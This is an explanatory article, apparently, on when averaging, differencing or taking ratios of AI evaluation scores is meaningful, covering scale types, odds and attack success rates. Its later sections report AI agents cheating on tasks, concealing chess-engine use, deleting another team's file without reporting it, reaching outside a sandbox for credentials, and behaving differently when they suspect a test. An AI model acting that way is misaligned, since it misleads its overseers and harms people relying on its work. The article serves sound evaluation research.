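# When averaging or comparing AI evaluation scores is mathematically meaningful

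## Scales, permitted rescalings and meaningful statements

Representational measurement theory studies how numbers can represent properties of things, and which conclusions drawn from those numbers are about the things themselves rather than the choice of numbers. Physicists, mathematicians and psychologists developed it from the late nineteenth century onwards, first for lengths, weights and temperatures and later for sensations and mental abilities. Its theorems are not in doubt, but philosophers still disagree about what the theory achieves (Rizza 2025, *Synthese*).

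To score an AI model, a developer or an outside tester runs it on a benchmark (a fixed set of test items) and applies a metric, a rule that turns the model's behaviour on the test into a number. People then average, subtract and divide these scores and rank models by them, usually to learn about an attribute of the model, such as mathematical ability or resistance to misuse. The arithmetic helps with this only if it tracks that attribute.

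Suppose human graders mark three answers from each of two models on a scale from 1 (unusable) to 5 (excellent). Model A gets 3, 3 and 3, and model B gets 1, 2 and 5. A's mean is 3 and B's is about 2.67, so A leads. Now suppose we write the top grade as 10 instead of 5 and keep the other four grades the same. The graders' judgements and the order of the grades haven't changed, but B's mean is now about 4.33, so B leads.

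The 1 to 5 coding is customary and its numbers are evenly spaced, but justifying it over the other coding requires a fact about the answers themselves, for instance evidence that the improvement from "good" to "excellent" is as large as the improvement from "adequate" to "good". Without such a fact, the two codings carry the same information, and the claim that A has the higher average depends partly on which coding is used. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* similarly notes that when people rate their agreement from 1 to 7 on a questionnaire, there is no obvious reason to think that the steps from 5 to 6 and from 6 to 7 are equal increments in strength of opinion.

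### Measurement as a map from facts to numbers

With length, the facts that the grades lack are available. Anyone can lay two rods side by side and see which is longer, and anyone can lay two rods end to end and treat the result as a third rod. To measure length is to find a function *f* that gives each rod a number in such a way that:

- rod *a* is longer than rod *b* exactly when *f*(*a*) > *f*(*b*);
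- if rod *c* matches *a* and *b* laid end to end, then *f*(*c*) = *f*(*a*) + *f*(*b*).

The function represents relations among rods as relations among numbers. Mathematicians call such a structure-preserving map a homomorphism. It can give two rods the same number, since they may have the same length.

Suppes and Zinnes (1963), in *Basic Measurement Theory*, divided measurement theory into two problems, each with its own kind of theorem. A representation theorem proves that a suitable map exists if the observed relations meet certain conditions. "Longer than", for example, has to be transitive, so if *a* is longer than *b* and *b* is longer than *c*, then *a* must be longer than *c*. A uniqueness theorem proves how any two suitable maps must be related, which establishes how much freedom remains in choosing one.

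To show uniqueness for length, let *f* and *g* both satisfy the two conditions. They order the rods the same way, so *g* = φ(*f*) for some strictly increasing function φ. They also both turn laying end to end into addition, so φ(*x* + *y*) = φ(*x*) + φ(*y*). Laying *n* equal rods in a row then gives φ(*nx*) = *n*φ(*x*), so the value of φ at one length determines its value at every positive rational multiple of that length. Because φ is increasing, these values also determine it everywhere in between. Hence φ(*x*) = *kx* for some positive *k*. The only free choice in measuring length is therefore the unit. Multiplying by 2.54, for example, converts inches to centimetres and loses no information about the rods.

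A permitted rescaling (an "admissible transformation" in the technical literature) is a change of numbers that represents the same facts equally well. For length, the permitted rescalings are multiplications by a positive constant. If we could only compare rods side by side, not lay them end to end, the second condition would no longer apply, and the square or cube of the length would represent the facts as well as the length does. The graders in the example have likewise supplied only an order, so a coding with 10 at the top is as good as one with 5 at the top.

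Inspecting a column of numbers therefore cannot show what kind of scale they are on. Suppes and Zinnes insist that this depends on which facts the numbers represent and on which relations among numbers represent them. Knowing the name of the attribute isn't enough either. The Mohs test of mineral hardness records which minerals scratch which and yields only an order, whereas the methods of Brinell, Vickers and Knoop allow ratio scales of hardness, according to the encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science*. Whether hardness is ordinal therefore depends on the measurement procedure, and the same is true of capability.

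### Scale types

The psychologist S. S. Stevens proposed the standard classification of scales in 1946 and refined it over the next decade or so. The types differ in their permitted rescalings.

- An **ordinal scale** fixes only order. Every strictly increasing rescaling is permitted.
- An **interval scale** also fixes the ratios of differences. The permitted rescalings are *ax* + *b* with *a* positive. Celsius and Fahrenheit are the usual examples: °F = 1.8 × °C + 32.
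- A **ratio scale** has a true zero, and the only permitted rescaling is multiplication by a positive constant. Length, mass and duration are on ratio scales.
- A **log-interval scale** applies to positive numbers and permits *kx*ᵃ, with *k* and *a* both positive. It fixes which of two ratios is the larger but not how large either one is. Taking logarithms turns it into an interval scale, because log(*kx*ᵃ) = *a* log *x* + log *k*.
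- An **absolute scale** permits no rescaling at all. Counts and probabilities belong here. If seven people are in a room, no choice of unit makes it eight.

Stevens also had a nominal scale, on which numbers serve merely as labels, like the numbers on football shirts.

The table below shows, for each scale type, which claims stay true under every permitted rescaling. "No" means that a permitted rescaling can turn the claim from true to false for some sets of scores, but not necessarily for all. For example, if model B's grades had been 1, 2 and 2, A would have kept the higher mean under any coding that preserves the order.

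| Claim | Ordinal | Interval | Log-interval | Ratio | Absolute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A scores higher than B | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| The gap between A and B is larger than the gap between C and D | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
| The ratio of A to B is larger than the ratio of C to D | no | no | yes | yes | yes |
| A scores twice as much as B | no | no | no | yes | yes |
| One group of scores has a higher mean than another | no | yes | no | yes | yes |
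| A scores above 30 (no unit named) | no | no | no | no | yes |

Squaring scores is permitted on a log-interval scale, but it can reverse the order of their arithmetic means. Scores of 1 and 8 have a lower mean than scores of 5 and 5 (4.5 against 5), but a higher mean after squaring (32.5 against 25). Permitted rescalings don't change the order of geometric means (the nth root of the product of n scores).

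Suppes and Zinnes also describe a type between ordinal and interval, the hyperordinal scale, which fixes the order of the objects and the order of the gaps between them. On such a scale, 1, 2, 4 and 8 can be replaced by 1, 2, 5 and 15 because the gaps keep their order. How close this comes to an interval scale depends on the number of objects. With three objects at 1, 1.5 and 3, we know only that the second gap is larger than the first, so once the first two values are fixed, the third can be anything above 2. With twenty or more objects, and no gap far out of proportion to the rest, the order of the gaps leaves little room to change any one value. Comparing three or four models is therefore a weak basis for treating the units as equal, even when people can reliably judge which improvement was bigger.

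### The definition of meaningfulness

Suppes and Zinnes gave the definition that most later work has adopted: a numerical statement is meaningful if and only if its truth or falsity stays the same under every permitted rescaling of the measurements in it. Fred Roberts developed the idea at length in a 1979 book. *Meaningful, useful and legitimate information in the use of index numbers* (Roberts, Roberts and Tsoukiàs, 2025) gives the current formulation, which adds that the truth or falsity of a statement involving several scales must stay the same when each scale is rescaled independently. This condition is important for anyone who averages scores from different tests.

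Take first a claim about the weather: "it is twice as hot today as it was yesterday". If today's temperature is 80 degrees Fahrenheit and yesterday's was 40, the claim is true in Fahrenheit. In Celsius the same two days are at 26.67 and 4.44 degrees, and the ratio is about six. Celsius and Fahrenheit record the same facts, so the claim is meaningless for temperatures on an interval scale. (It becomes meaningful on the Kelvin scale, whose zero is not a convention.)

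On an interval scale, "twice the improvement" can be meaningful even where "twice the score" is not, because ratios of differences don't depend on the scale's unit or zero point. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three days at 60, 79 and 99 degrees Fahrenheit. The temperature rises by 19 degrees and then by 20, a ratio of 0.95. In Celsius the rises are 10.55 and 11.09 degrees, and the ratio is again 0.95. The 32 added in converting Celsius to Fahrenheit cancels in each subtraction, and the factor of 1.8 cancels in the division. Even specialists can overlook this. Roberts and colleagues offer "policy *x* achieves a 10% larger temperature decrease than policy *y*" as a claim that could be true in Fahrenheit and false in Celsius, but a decrease is a difference, so the ratio of two decreases is the same on both scales.

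Suppose model X passes 80 of 100 test items and model Y passes 40. X has passed twice as many items as Y, and reporting the results in another form doesn't change that. But if the claim is that X has twice as much of an attribute such as mathematical ability, and we know only that a higher share of passes goes with more of it, then "twice" is as meaningless as it was in the weather example. The odds of passing, which are passes divided by failures, would represent the attribute equally well, because they strictly increase with the share and can be converted back to it without loss. X's odds are 80/20, or 4, and Y's are 40/60, or about 0.67, so measured by odds X would be six times as good.

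The definition applies to whole statements, not to operations, so the often taught rule that "you cannot add interval data" is wrong. Some statements that involve adding interval data are meaningful and others are not. A permitted rescaling *ax* + *b* changes the mean of every group of scores to *a* times the old mean plus *b*, whatever the group's size, so the order of the means stays the same. The order of sums can change. Suppes and Zinnes give the example of three objects with values 1, 2 and 2. The first two values add up to more than the third, but after subtracting 1 from every value, which an interval scale permits, the comparison is between 0 + 1 and 1, and the claim is false. This happens because the constant is subtracted twice on one side and once on the other. Comparing two models' total scores over different numbers of tasks has the same problem, but comparing their means does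 not. Researchers have long disagreed about whether scale type should restrict their choice of statistics, but they agree on the algebra.

In this theory, a claim is "meaningless" if its truth depends on an arbitrary choice. The word is unfortunate, because calling a claim meaningless does not mean that it is false or that nobody should use it. Roberts and colleagues point out that "my weight is 1000 times what it was a year ago" is meaningful, since it is false in both kilograms and pounds. They also report an objection by the psychologist Joel Michell, who argued in 1986 that the term encourages people to disregard statements they sometimes should heed.

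A meaningless claim is often easy to repair by stating the choice it depends on. "This person's body mass index is at least 30" has no fixed truth value until someone gives the units, as Roberts and colleagues note in slides on the same subject, but with kilograms and metres understood it is a routine medical statement. "Model A has the higher mean when the grades count 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5" is likewise true, and recoding the grades doesn't change that. The choice of those five numbers is still arbitrary. Suppes and Zinnes propose a way to see that a choice is arbitrary. If Fahrenheit were more than a convention, some meteorological experiment could distinguish it from Celsius, and the idea of such an experiment is absurd. For grades, a corresponding experiment is conceivable. Researchers could measure how much users would pay to move an answer from each grade to the next, and a stable result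 would be a reason to prefer one coding, at least for purposes where willingness to pay is relevant.

Even without that, the grades support several claims. In three answers, B falls below 3 twice and reaches the top grade once, while A does neither. A's median grade is 3 and B's is 2, both before and after the recoding. The definition is only a first test of meaningfulness, and Suppes and Zinnes allow that it may be necessary but not sufficient.

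### The score and the attribute

The example of models X and Y had two answers because a score can both report a test result and indicate an underlying attribute. The share of items passed on a test is on an absolute scale because it is one count divided by another and has no unit to choose. Differences, ratios and averages of such shares are therefore all meaningful as descriptions of test results. When the same share is used to indicate an attribute, it may only rank the models.

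Gregory Lewis (2026), in the essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, describes two steps in interpreting a score. The first goes from the measurement to the thing measured, and the second from the thing measured to what we care about. On a school test, the first step depends on how reliable the test is, and the second on whether the trait it measures is really mathematical ability. Claims about order hold up fairly well through both steps. If one pupil scores 6 out of 10 and another 4, the first is probably the better mathematician, all else equal. Claims about size require a nearly lawlike relationship at each step, and Lewis calls it "facially absurd" to conclude from these scores that the first pupil is 50% better at maths.

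Sometimes the steps hold. A person who takes 20 seconds to run 100 metres is roughly half as fast as a professional sprinter, because the time is a good measure of running speed and running speed is what people mean by "fast". For footballing ability, the first step holds but the second fails. Running speed has a ratio scale and helps a footballer, but footballing ability does not rise in proportion to it. Lewis thinks most benchmarks resemble football in this respect. A small gain in score might go with a large gain in capability or with hardly any, and the relation could change from one part of the scale to another.

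The observed share estimates the model's chance of passing further items of the same kind, which is distinct from the attribute itself. This estimate is subject to sampling error but raises no problem of scale type, since a probability is also on an absolute scale. Statistical confidence intervals around a benchmark score usually describe this sampling error. They can be very narrow while the relation between passing such items and having the ability is still entirely unsettled, and running more items does not settle it.

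Lewis holds that scores are at least roughly ordinal signs of capability. This is a weaker claim than saying they form an interval scale, but it can still be false, and the evidence for it varies from test to test. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026), a paper on attempts to provoke AI systems into harmful behaviour, mentions the familiar case of contamination, in which test items have leaked into a model's training data. Comparing an earlier version with a contaminated later one is invalid, and the higher score need not belong to the more capable version. Grades can have a similar defect. *Rating the Raters* (2026) fitted a statistical model to the grades that language models gave to text, and found that on some rating scales the steps between neighbouring grades were not in the expected order, even though the raters mostly agreed with one another.

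For some people, the share of items passed is itself what matters. A firm with a steady supply of jobs like those in the test, each worth the same when done, gains twice as much from a model that completes twice as many. It can average scores and take their ratios because it isn't using them to measure a hidden attribute. Lewis grants something close to this for competitive games, where being good at the game is very nearly the same as winning. Much of the argument over whether averages and ratios of scores are legitimate arises because one side defends the score as a count while the other attacks it as a measure of ability, and both can be right. It is a mistake to average scores as counts and then report the result as a measure of ability, which is easily done when a leaderboard column is labelled "reasoning" instead of "share of these 500 items passed".

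### Measurement theory in AI evaluation

Much of the measurement theory used in AI evaluation comes from the social sciences and concerns validity, or whether a test captures the intended concept. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, separate four levels: the loose background concept, an explicit definition of it, the instrument, and the individual measurements. They mention that measurements come on nominal, ordinal, interval and ratio scales but do not ask which conclusions each type of scale allows. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) comes closer to this question by examining whether differences between safety scores are interpretable when compared across models, benchmarks or time.

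*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) notes that a mean is well justified on an interval scale. It also reports that some researchers treat ability estimates from statistical models of test answers as interval measurements, while others regard them as fixed only up to a strictly increasing rescaling. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) criticizes leaderboards for routinely treating ordinal scores as interval data, and warns that this can reverse estimated effects in a way that more data will not correct.

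*Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* (Perrier, 2025) makes the most explicit proposal. It proposes that anyone who claims to measure something about an AI system should declare four things: the set of objects and relations under study, the numerical system, the map from the first to the second, and the group of rescalings that preserve the information. A reader could then work out which comparisons the claim supports, much as with the table above. The paper is an extended abstract that outlines a programme and does not apply it to any actual benchmark.

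Perrier supplies a table that matches Stevens's four scale types with AI examples. Classifying models by architecture is nominal. A leaderboard ranking is ordinal because it shows that one model is better than another, but not by how much. A hypothetical capability score from a statistical model of test answers is interval. Training time, energy consumption and parameter count are ratio. The table has no row for absolute scales, which is where the share of items passed, the number most leaderboards report, would belong. Parameter count would also belong there, since it is a count. The omission matters because a reader might conclude that benchmark results are only ordinal, when they are absolute as facts about the test and, in most cases, at best ordinal as signs of capability.

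Perrier also asks whether the relation "is at least as capable as" satisfies the conditions that a representation theorem needs. One condition is completeness, which requires that, for any two models, at least one is at least as capable as the other. If model A is better at some tasks and model B at others, and nothing settles how much each task should count, completeness may fail. If it does, giving each model a single number cannot represent the facts, even on an ordinal scale. This problem arises before any question of rescaling. The facts then support only a partial ranking, which leaves some pairs of models unordered.

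## Differences and ratios of safety scores

Most safety scores are failure rates. A tester gives a model a set of cases in which it could do something harmful or forbidden, counts the cases in which it does, and divides by the total. Some testers instead publish the share of safe responses. Like the share of items passed, both numbers are on an absolute scale when used to describe results on the test itself, so "model A failed half as often as model B on these cases" and "A had five fewer failures per hundred cases" are both meaningful.

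People usually want to claim something broader than a difference in test results. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of tests someone built. "Safer" only ranks the models. "Twice as safe" requires a scale of safety with a true zero, and "five points safer" requires one with equal steps. If the share of safe responses only ranks models by safety, the odds of a safe response rank them equally well, just as the odds of passing did for ability. Rises from 50% to 55% and from 94% to 99% are both five points, and both remove 50 failures per 1,000 cases. In odds, the first is a rise from 1 to 1.2 and the second a rise from 15.7 to 99, so we can't tell from the test results which model gained more safety.

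### Successes, failures and odds

Suppose model A responds safely in 99% of cases and model B in 98%. "A gives 1% more safe responses" and "A fails half as often" are both correct, but they leave very different impressions. The table compares A with B in three ways, first by safe responses and then by failures.

| Summary | Counting safe responses | Counting failures |
|---|---|---|
| Difference, A minus B | +1 point | −1 point |
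| Ratio, A to B | 99/98 = 1.01 | 1/2 = 0.5 |
| Odds ratio, A to B | 99/49 = 2.02 | 49/99 = 0.495 |

Swapping success for failure changes the sign of the difference but not its size, and it turns the odds ratio into its reciprocal. If model A's odds of being safe are 2.02 times model B's, then B's odds of failing are 2.02 times A's. With plain ratios, if the safe shares are *p* and *q*, neither *p*/*q* nor (1 − *p*)/(1 − *q*) determines the other. For example, two models that are safe in 99% and 98% of cases have failure rates in the ratio 1 to 2, and so do two models that are safe in 80% and 60% of cases, but the safe shares differ by a factor of 1.01 in the first pair and 1.33 in the second. Anyone who reports a ratio therefore has to state whether it compares safe shares, failure rates or odds.

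Both ratios are meaningful, and which one to use depends on what the reader wants to know. In safety, that is often how much harm to expect. Suppose a firm sends a model *N* requests, each failure does harm *c* on average, and a safe response does none. If the failure rate is *f*, expected harm is *N* × *c* × *f*. Harm has a true zero, and *N* and *c* cancel in the ratio of the two models' expected harm, so B's expected harm is exactly twice A's. The factor of 2 is the right summary of 98% against 99% here, because the factor of 1.01 mostly reflects the responses that did no harm.

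The calculation assumes that the firm's requests resemble the test cases, that the two models' failures do equal harm on average, and that the firm would use both models equally. The last assumption can easily be wrong, because people may trust a safer model with more work. If the firm sends A three times as many requests as it would have sent B, A does 1.5 times as much harm as B would have.

The difference between two models' safety scores shows how many failures switching models would prevent, which a buyer needs to know to weigh safety against price. Switching from B, which fails 2% of the time, to A, which fails 1% of the time, prevents one failure per hundred requests. Switching from a model that fails 41% of the time to one that fails 40% of the time prevents just as many, although the ratio of failure rates is 2 in the first case and 1.025 in the second. The ratio is also 2 when failures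 fall from two to one per 100,000 requests, but that switch prevents only one failure per 100,000 requests.

The odds ratio is harder to interpret, but it is useful when failures are over- or underrepresented in the sample. Suppose models A and B each handle 10,000 requests, and reviewers archive every failure but only one safe response in a hundred. A's archive holds 100 failures and 99 safe responses, and B's holds 200 and 98. Failures make up 50% of A's archive and 67% of B's, which preserves neither the difference nor the ratio of the original failure rates, 1% and 2%. The odds of failure in the archives are 100/99 and 200/98, and B's are still 2.02 times A's, because the sampling multiplies both models' odds by 100 and that factor cancels in the ratio. Epidemiologists rely on the same property when they study a disease by recruiting patients and healthy people separately.

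The odds ratio is close to the ratio of failure rates when failures are rare, as it is here, but not when they are common. For example, failure rates of 80% and 40% have a ratio of 2, but their odds are 4 and 0.67, so the odds ratio is 6. It would be a mistake to report this as "six times as likely to fail".

### What an attack success rate estimates

In red teaming, testers try to provoke undesirable behaviour. They often report an attack success rate and use it to compare systems or methods of attack. *Comparison requires valid measurement* explains when such a comparison supports a conclusion. It starts by distinguishing an estimate from the quantity it estimates (the "estimand" in statistics).

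The paper compares attack success rates to clinical trial results. Suppose 65% of patients on a new treatment survive for three years, compared with 40% of those on the standard treatment. These figures describe what happened in the trial. A doctor who prefers the new treatment is also making a claim about future patients and judging that "better" should mean three-year survival, whatever the side effects or costs. An attack success rate likewise estimates a probability over a larger population of attempts. To define that probability, the tester has to state what counts as success, which harmful goals attackers pursue and how often, what resources and information they have, and how the results of several attempts at one goal combine into a single success or failure.

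A comparison is meaningful if it meets two conditions. The first, conceptual coherence, is that it makes sense to compare the estimated quantities. Comparing two-year survival on one treatment with three-year survival on another fails this condition, however many patients take part. The second, measurement validity, is that the observed rates accurately measure those quantities.

The paper finds that a well-known comparison of two attack methods, with success rates of 0.89 and 0.31, lacks coherence. For the first method, the testers drew 392 responses to each harmful request and in effect counted a success if any of them was harmful. For the second, they drew a single response. If a request has only a 1% chance of success on each attempt, the chance of at least one success in 392 attempts is 1 − 0.99³⁹², or about 98%. The gap between 0.89 and 0.31 therefore can't show which method works better.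 The paper also checks another study, in which the best method had a success rate of 0.88 against one older model and most of the others were below 0.6. Merely repeating the original requests 50 times produced a rate of 0.83 on the same model. The two experiments used different judges, so 0.83 and 0.88 are not strictly comparable, but much of the published methods' apparent power may have come from the number of attempts.

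A safety score can be invalid because of its test cases. In the second study, the unaltered requests already "succeeded" between 31% and 52% of the time, depending on the model. Many of these requests were harmless, such as one for tips on using adult dating apps. Ten requests about political activities were supposed to violate OpenAI's rules, but according to the paper, only one clearly did, seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answered all ten would have a high attack success rate but might have done little wrong.

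Validity can also fail through the judge, the person or program that decides whether each response was harmful. Let *α* be the true rate of harmful responses, *t* the share of harmful responses that the judge catches, and *u* the share of harmless ones that it wrongly flags. The expected observed rate is

*tα* + *u*(1 − *α*).

In the paper's example, two systems have the same true rate of harmful responses, 0.5, and the judge is right 80% of the time on each. The expected observed rates are 0.46 and 0.60 because the judge makes different kinds of errors on the two systems. These figures imply that it catches 76% of the first system's harmful responses and wrongly flags 16% of its harmless ones, compared with 90% and 30% for the second.

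Even a judge with the same error rates on both systems can distort the ratio of their failure rates. The formula is equivalent to *u* + (*t* − *u*)*α*, which has the form *ax* + *b*, with *a* positive for any judge better than chance. If *t* and *u* are unknown, the observed rates therefore measure the true rates only on an interval scale, and their ratios can mislead. For example, if the true failure rates are 1% and 2%, and the judge catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 5% of safe responses, the expected observed rates are 5.85% and 6.7%. Their ratio is about 1.15, while the true ratio is 2. This matters most for the safest models, because false alarms can then outnumber real failures. A tester who has estimated *t* and *u* from a sample of carefully checked responses can correct the observed rate by subtracting *u* and dividing by *t* − *u*.

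Researchers who study cheating by AI agents have the same difficulty. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) points out that they usually rely on human inspection or on language models as judges, and both can be unreliable. It instead plants detectable opportunities to cheat in the tasks, so that a program can identify with certainty whether an agent took one. The resulting rate has little judge error, but it covers only the planted opportunities, and a tester needs a further argument to extend it to others. Asking agents whether they cheated is a poor substitute. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that models did not consistently admit attempted cheating, and described it as wrong less than half the time.

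### One attempt and many attempts

A one-attempt failure rate and a many-attempt failure rate could be computed from each other if every request had the same chance *p* of producing a failure on each attempt and attempts were independent. The chance of at least one failure in *k* attempts would then be 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which strictly increases with *p*, so the two rates would always rank systems in the same order.

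Real systems fail more often on some prompts than on others. Suppose system A has a 0.05 probability of failing on each prompt. System B fails with probability 0.8 on a tenth of the prompts and never fails on the rest. The table shows the share of prompts on which each system fails at least once.

| Attempts per prompt | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.0% | 8.0% |
| 2 | 9.8% | 9.6% |
| 10 | 40.1% | 10.0% |
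| 50 | 92.3% | 10.0% |

A looks safer with one attempt, and B looks safer with two or more. A strictly increasing function can't reverse an order, so no permitted rescaling, even an ordinal one, converts the first row into the last. No other function does either, because systems with equal one-attempt rates can have different many-attempt rates. For example, a third system that failed on every prompt with probability 0.08 would match B on one attempt but reach 98% on fifty.

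The one-attempt failure rate is the average over prompts of *p*, the model's chance of failing on a prompt in one attempt. The *k*-attempt rate is the average of 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ, which depends on how *p* varies from prompt to prompt. For a given one-attempt rate, the many-attempt rate is highest when *p* is the same for every prompt. It is lowest when the model always fails on some prompts and never on the others, because further attempts then add no failures. A one-attempt rate of 5% is therefore compatible with any fifty-attempt rate from 5% to 92%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* reports this effect in a real model. In most of the settings tested, the one-attempt rate stayed near 0.2 but the best-of-49 rate rose considerably, because the risk had spread to prompts on which the model had almost never failed before.

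Which rate matters depends on who is making the requests. For ordinary users who each make a request once, the one-attempt rate matters, and A is better. Against someone who can try fifty times, B is better on 90% of the prompts. But an attacker who already knows B's weak prompts, and needs only one of them, will succeed on the first attempt 80% of the time. Testers can publish the rate at several numbers of attempts so that readers can choose the one relevant to them.

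The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests launched in December 2026 by the security startup Gray Swan, contains rates of both kinds. For chemical and biological misuse, it gives the chance that an attacker gets past a model's safeguards in one attempt. For indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads, the headline figure is the chance that at least one of 15 different attacks succeeds. This ranges from 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon to 94.3% for Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) wrongly describes the higher figure as success in "94.3% of 15 attempts", which would be about 14 successes,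 when only one is needed.

The ratio of these two rates is 41. If each model's chance of failing were the same for every attack, the chances per attack would be about 0.16% and 17%, a ratio of about 112. That assumption is unlikely to hold, but the calculation shows that "41 times as vulnerable" is true only for a series of 15 attacks.

Gray Swan's summary of its public red-teaming contests gives another pair of rates. Participants succeeded in 2.8% of their 5.7 million attempts, but only 1,179 of the 4,508 participants (26%) ever succeeded. If everyone had made the average number of attempts, more than 1,200, with a 2.8% chance each time, almost everyone would have succeeded at least once. The successes must therefore be concentrated among certain participants, whether because of skill, persistence or choice of target. Both rates are correct, but neither can be calculated from the other.

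### Cheating rates and sandbox tests in 2026

Gray Swan's reward-hacking test measures the share of runs in which an agent cheats to complete ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. Scores range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Anthropic ran a narrower test of how often a model in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off computing environment) used credentials or files from outside it. Claude Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, Claude Opus 5.5 in 3.3%, and Claude Mythos 5 in 39%, according to Help Net Security (November 2026), *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*.

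| Models compared | Difference | Ratio of failure rates | Ratio of clean rates | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 62.0 points | 78.5 | 2.7 | 209 |
| Gemini 4 Neon (8.0%) and GPT-6.2 Astra (0.8%) | 7.2 points | 10 | 1.08 | 10.8 |
| Mythos 5 (39%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | 35.9 points | 12.6 | 1.6 | 20 |
| Opus 5.5 (3.3%) and Mythos 5.2 (3.1%) | 0.2 points | 1.06 | 1.002 | 1.07 |

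Each number in the table is meaningful as a description of one of the two tests. Mythos 5.2 reached outside the sandbox about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5 in the scenarios tested, but calling it "thirteen times as safe" would be meaningful only if harm were proportional to the rate. The table doesn't compare results across the two tests, because dividing 3.1% by 0.8% would mix two kinds of behaviour under different conditions.

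Ratios with a very small denominator are also imprecise. With rounding alone, the first ratio could be anywhere from about 74 to 84, and sampling error makes that range much wider. Faisal gives the 4.1% cheating rate of Claude Opus 5.5 a confidence interval from 1.2% to 7.8%. Even if Astra's 0.8% were exact, Opus 5.5 could be cheating between 1.5 and about 10 times as often as Astra. The 62-point gap between Gemini 3.8 Flash and Astra is much larger than these errors. But the gap between Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 is only 0.2 points, and a tester would need roughly 62,000 independent scenarios per model before a gap that small was two standard errors from zero.

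Equal scores on different tests don't necessarily mean equal behaviour. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs on Gray Swan's test. In *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, The Next Web reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 also cheated in 14.1% of 475 runs on AISI's cybersecurity tests. AISI's tasks required models to find a hidden "flag", and AISI counted any banned or out-of-scope action that an agent used as a shortcut to the goal as cheating. Gray Swan used ordinary tasks and its own criteria. Because the tests differed in these ways, the two models may differ greatly in their tendency to cheat.

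The ratio between two models' cheating rates depends on the instructions the models were given, and under different instructions even which model cheats more might change. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) ran 22 models on 23 cybersecurity tasks under three sets of instructions and audited all 1,518 runs. The propensity to cheat fell from 33.0% under the ordinary instructions to 8.5% under the strictest ones, but in four models a stricter prompt increased cheating.

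Kouremetis also shows how much a cheating rate depends on its denominator. Under the ordinary instructions, the models passed 41.5% of their tasks on average, but only 26.1% without cheating. Passes by cheating therefore made up 15.4% of runs and 37.1% of passes, and either figure could be reported as "the cheating rate".

In some cases it is unclear whether the model has cheated at all. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told a version of OpenAI's Astra that it was being tested on its own ability to play chess. The model used a chess engine in 20 of 20 games and never disclosed this. When Hoang defined "your own ability" as the model's own knowledge and reasoning, it used the engine in 0 of 5 games. With only five games, even a true rate of 45% would produce no engine use about one time in twenty. But the drop from 100% is too large to be chance, and it suggests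 that the first rate at least partly reflected how the model interpreted an ambiguous phrase.

#### Unequal severity

A failure rate counts every failure equally, however serious it is. In one example Faisal describes from Gray Swan's test, an agent meant to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was still using and finished without reporting it. An agent that tampers with its own scorer in an isolated exercise adds just as much to the rate. The sandbox figures also count a scenario once, whether the model read a stray file or used somebody's password.

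If one model cheats in 4% of runs and does 1 unit of harm each time, while another cheats in 1% of runs and does 10 units each time, the second has a quarter of the failure rate but does 2.5 times as much harm over the same number of runs. Reported incidents do vary in severity. Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 incidents publicly reported by users of AI agents. A language model rated 40.7% of them negligible, 38.1% minor, 17.1% significant and 3.4% severe. The reports are unverified and come from people who chose to post, so they do not give a failure rate for any model.

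The share of total harm that comes from severe incidents depends on how much weight each level gets, which the ratings don't specify. Severe incidents make up about 12% of the harm if the four levels count as 0, 1, 2 and 3, but about 62% if they count as 0, 1, 10 and 100. Both codings preserve the order of the levels. Readers can apply their own weights if testers publish a separate rate for each level. Publishing only the overall rate in effect gives every failure the same weight.

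#### Suspicion of being tested

According to Help Net Security, Mythos 5.2 voiced suspicion of being tested more often than other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. This can greatly affect a comparison of safety scores. Suppose a model suspects a test in 90% of runs and never misbehaves in those. If it misbehaves in 3.1% of runs overall, it misbehaves in 31% of the runs in which it doesn't suspect a test. Another model that misbehaves in 3.3% of runs, whether or not it suspects a test, would be far safer in real use despite its slightly worse score.

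These numbers are invented, and a model that voices suspicion of being tested may behave just as it would have otherwise. If suspicion cuts every model's failure rate by the same factor, ratios between models remain correct, but differences come out too small. If the factor varies from model to model, even the ranking of the models may be wrong. Testers would need to vary how realistic the scenarios are and see whether the failure rates change, since repeating the same test would not help.

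### Multiplying likelihood by severity

Anthropic describes a safety evaluation as covering both whether a response makes harm more likely and how severe the harm would be. Organisations often use ratings when nobody has good estimates of either. An assessor rates a hazard's likelihood from 1 (rare) to 5 (almost certain) and its severity from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic), then multiplies the two. The formula resembles the one for expected harm, probability times loss, but the ratings usually show only which hazards are more likely or more severe, not by how much.

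Suppose hazard P has likelihood 2 and severity 5, and hazard Q has 3 for both. Multiplying likelihood by severity gives P a score of 10 and Q a score of 9, so P gets priority. If the five likelihood levels are instead coded as 1, 2, 4, 5 and 6, their order is unchanged, but P still scores 10 and Q now scores 12, so Q gets priority.

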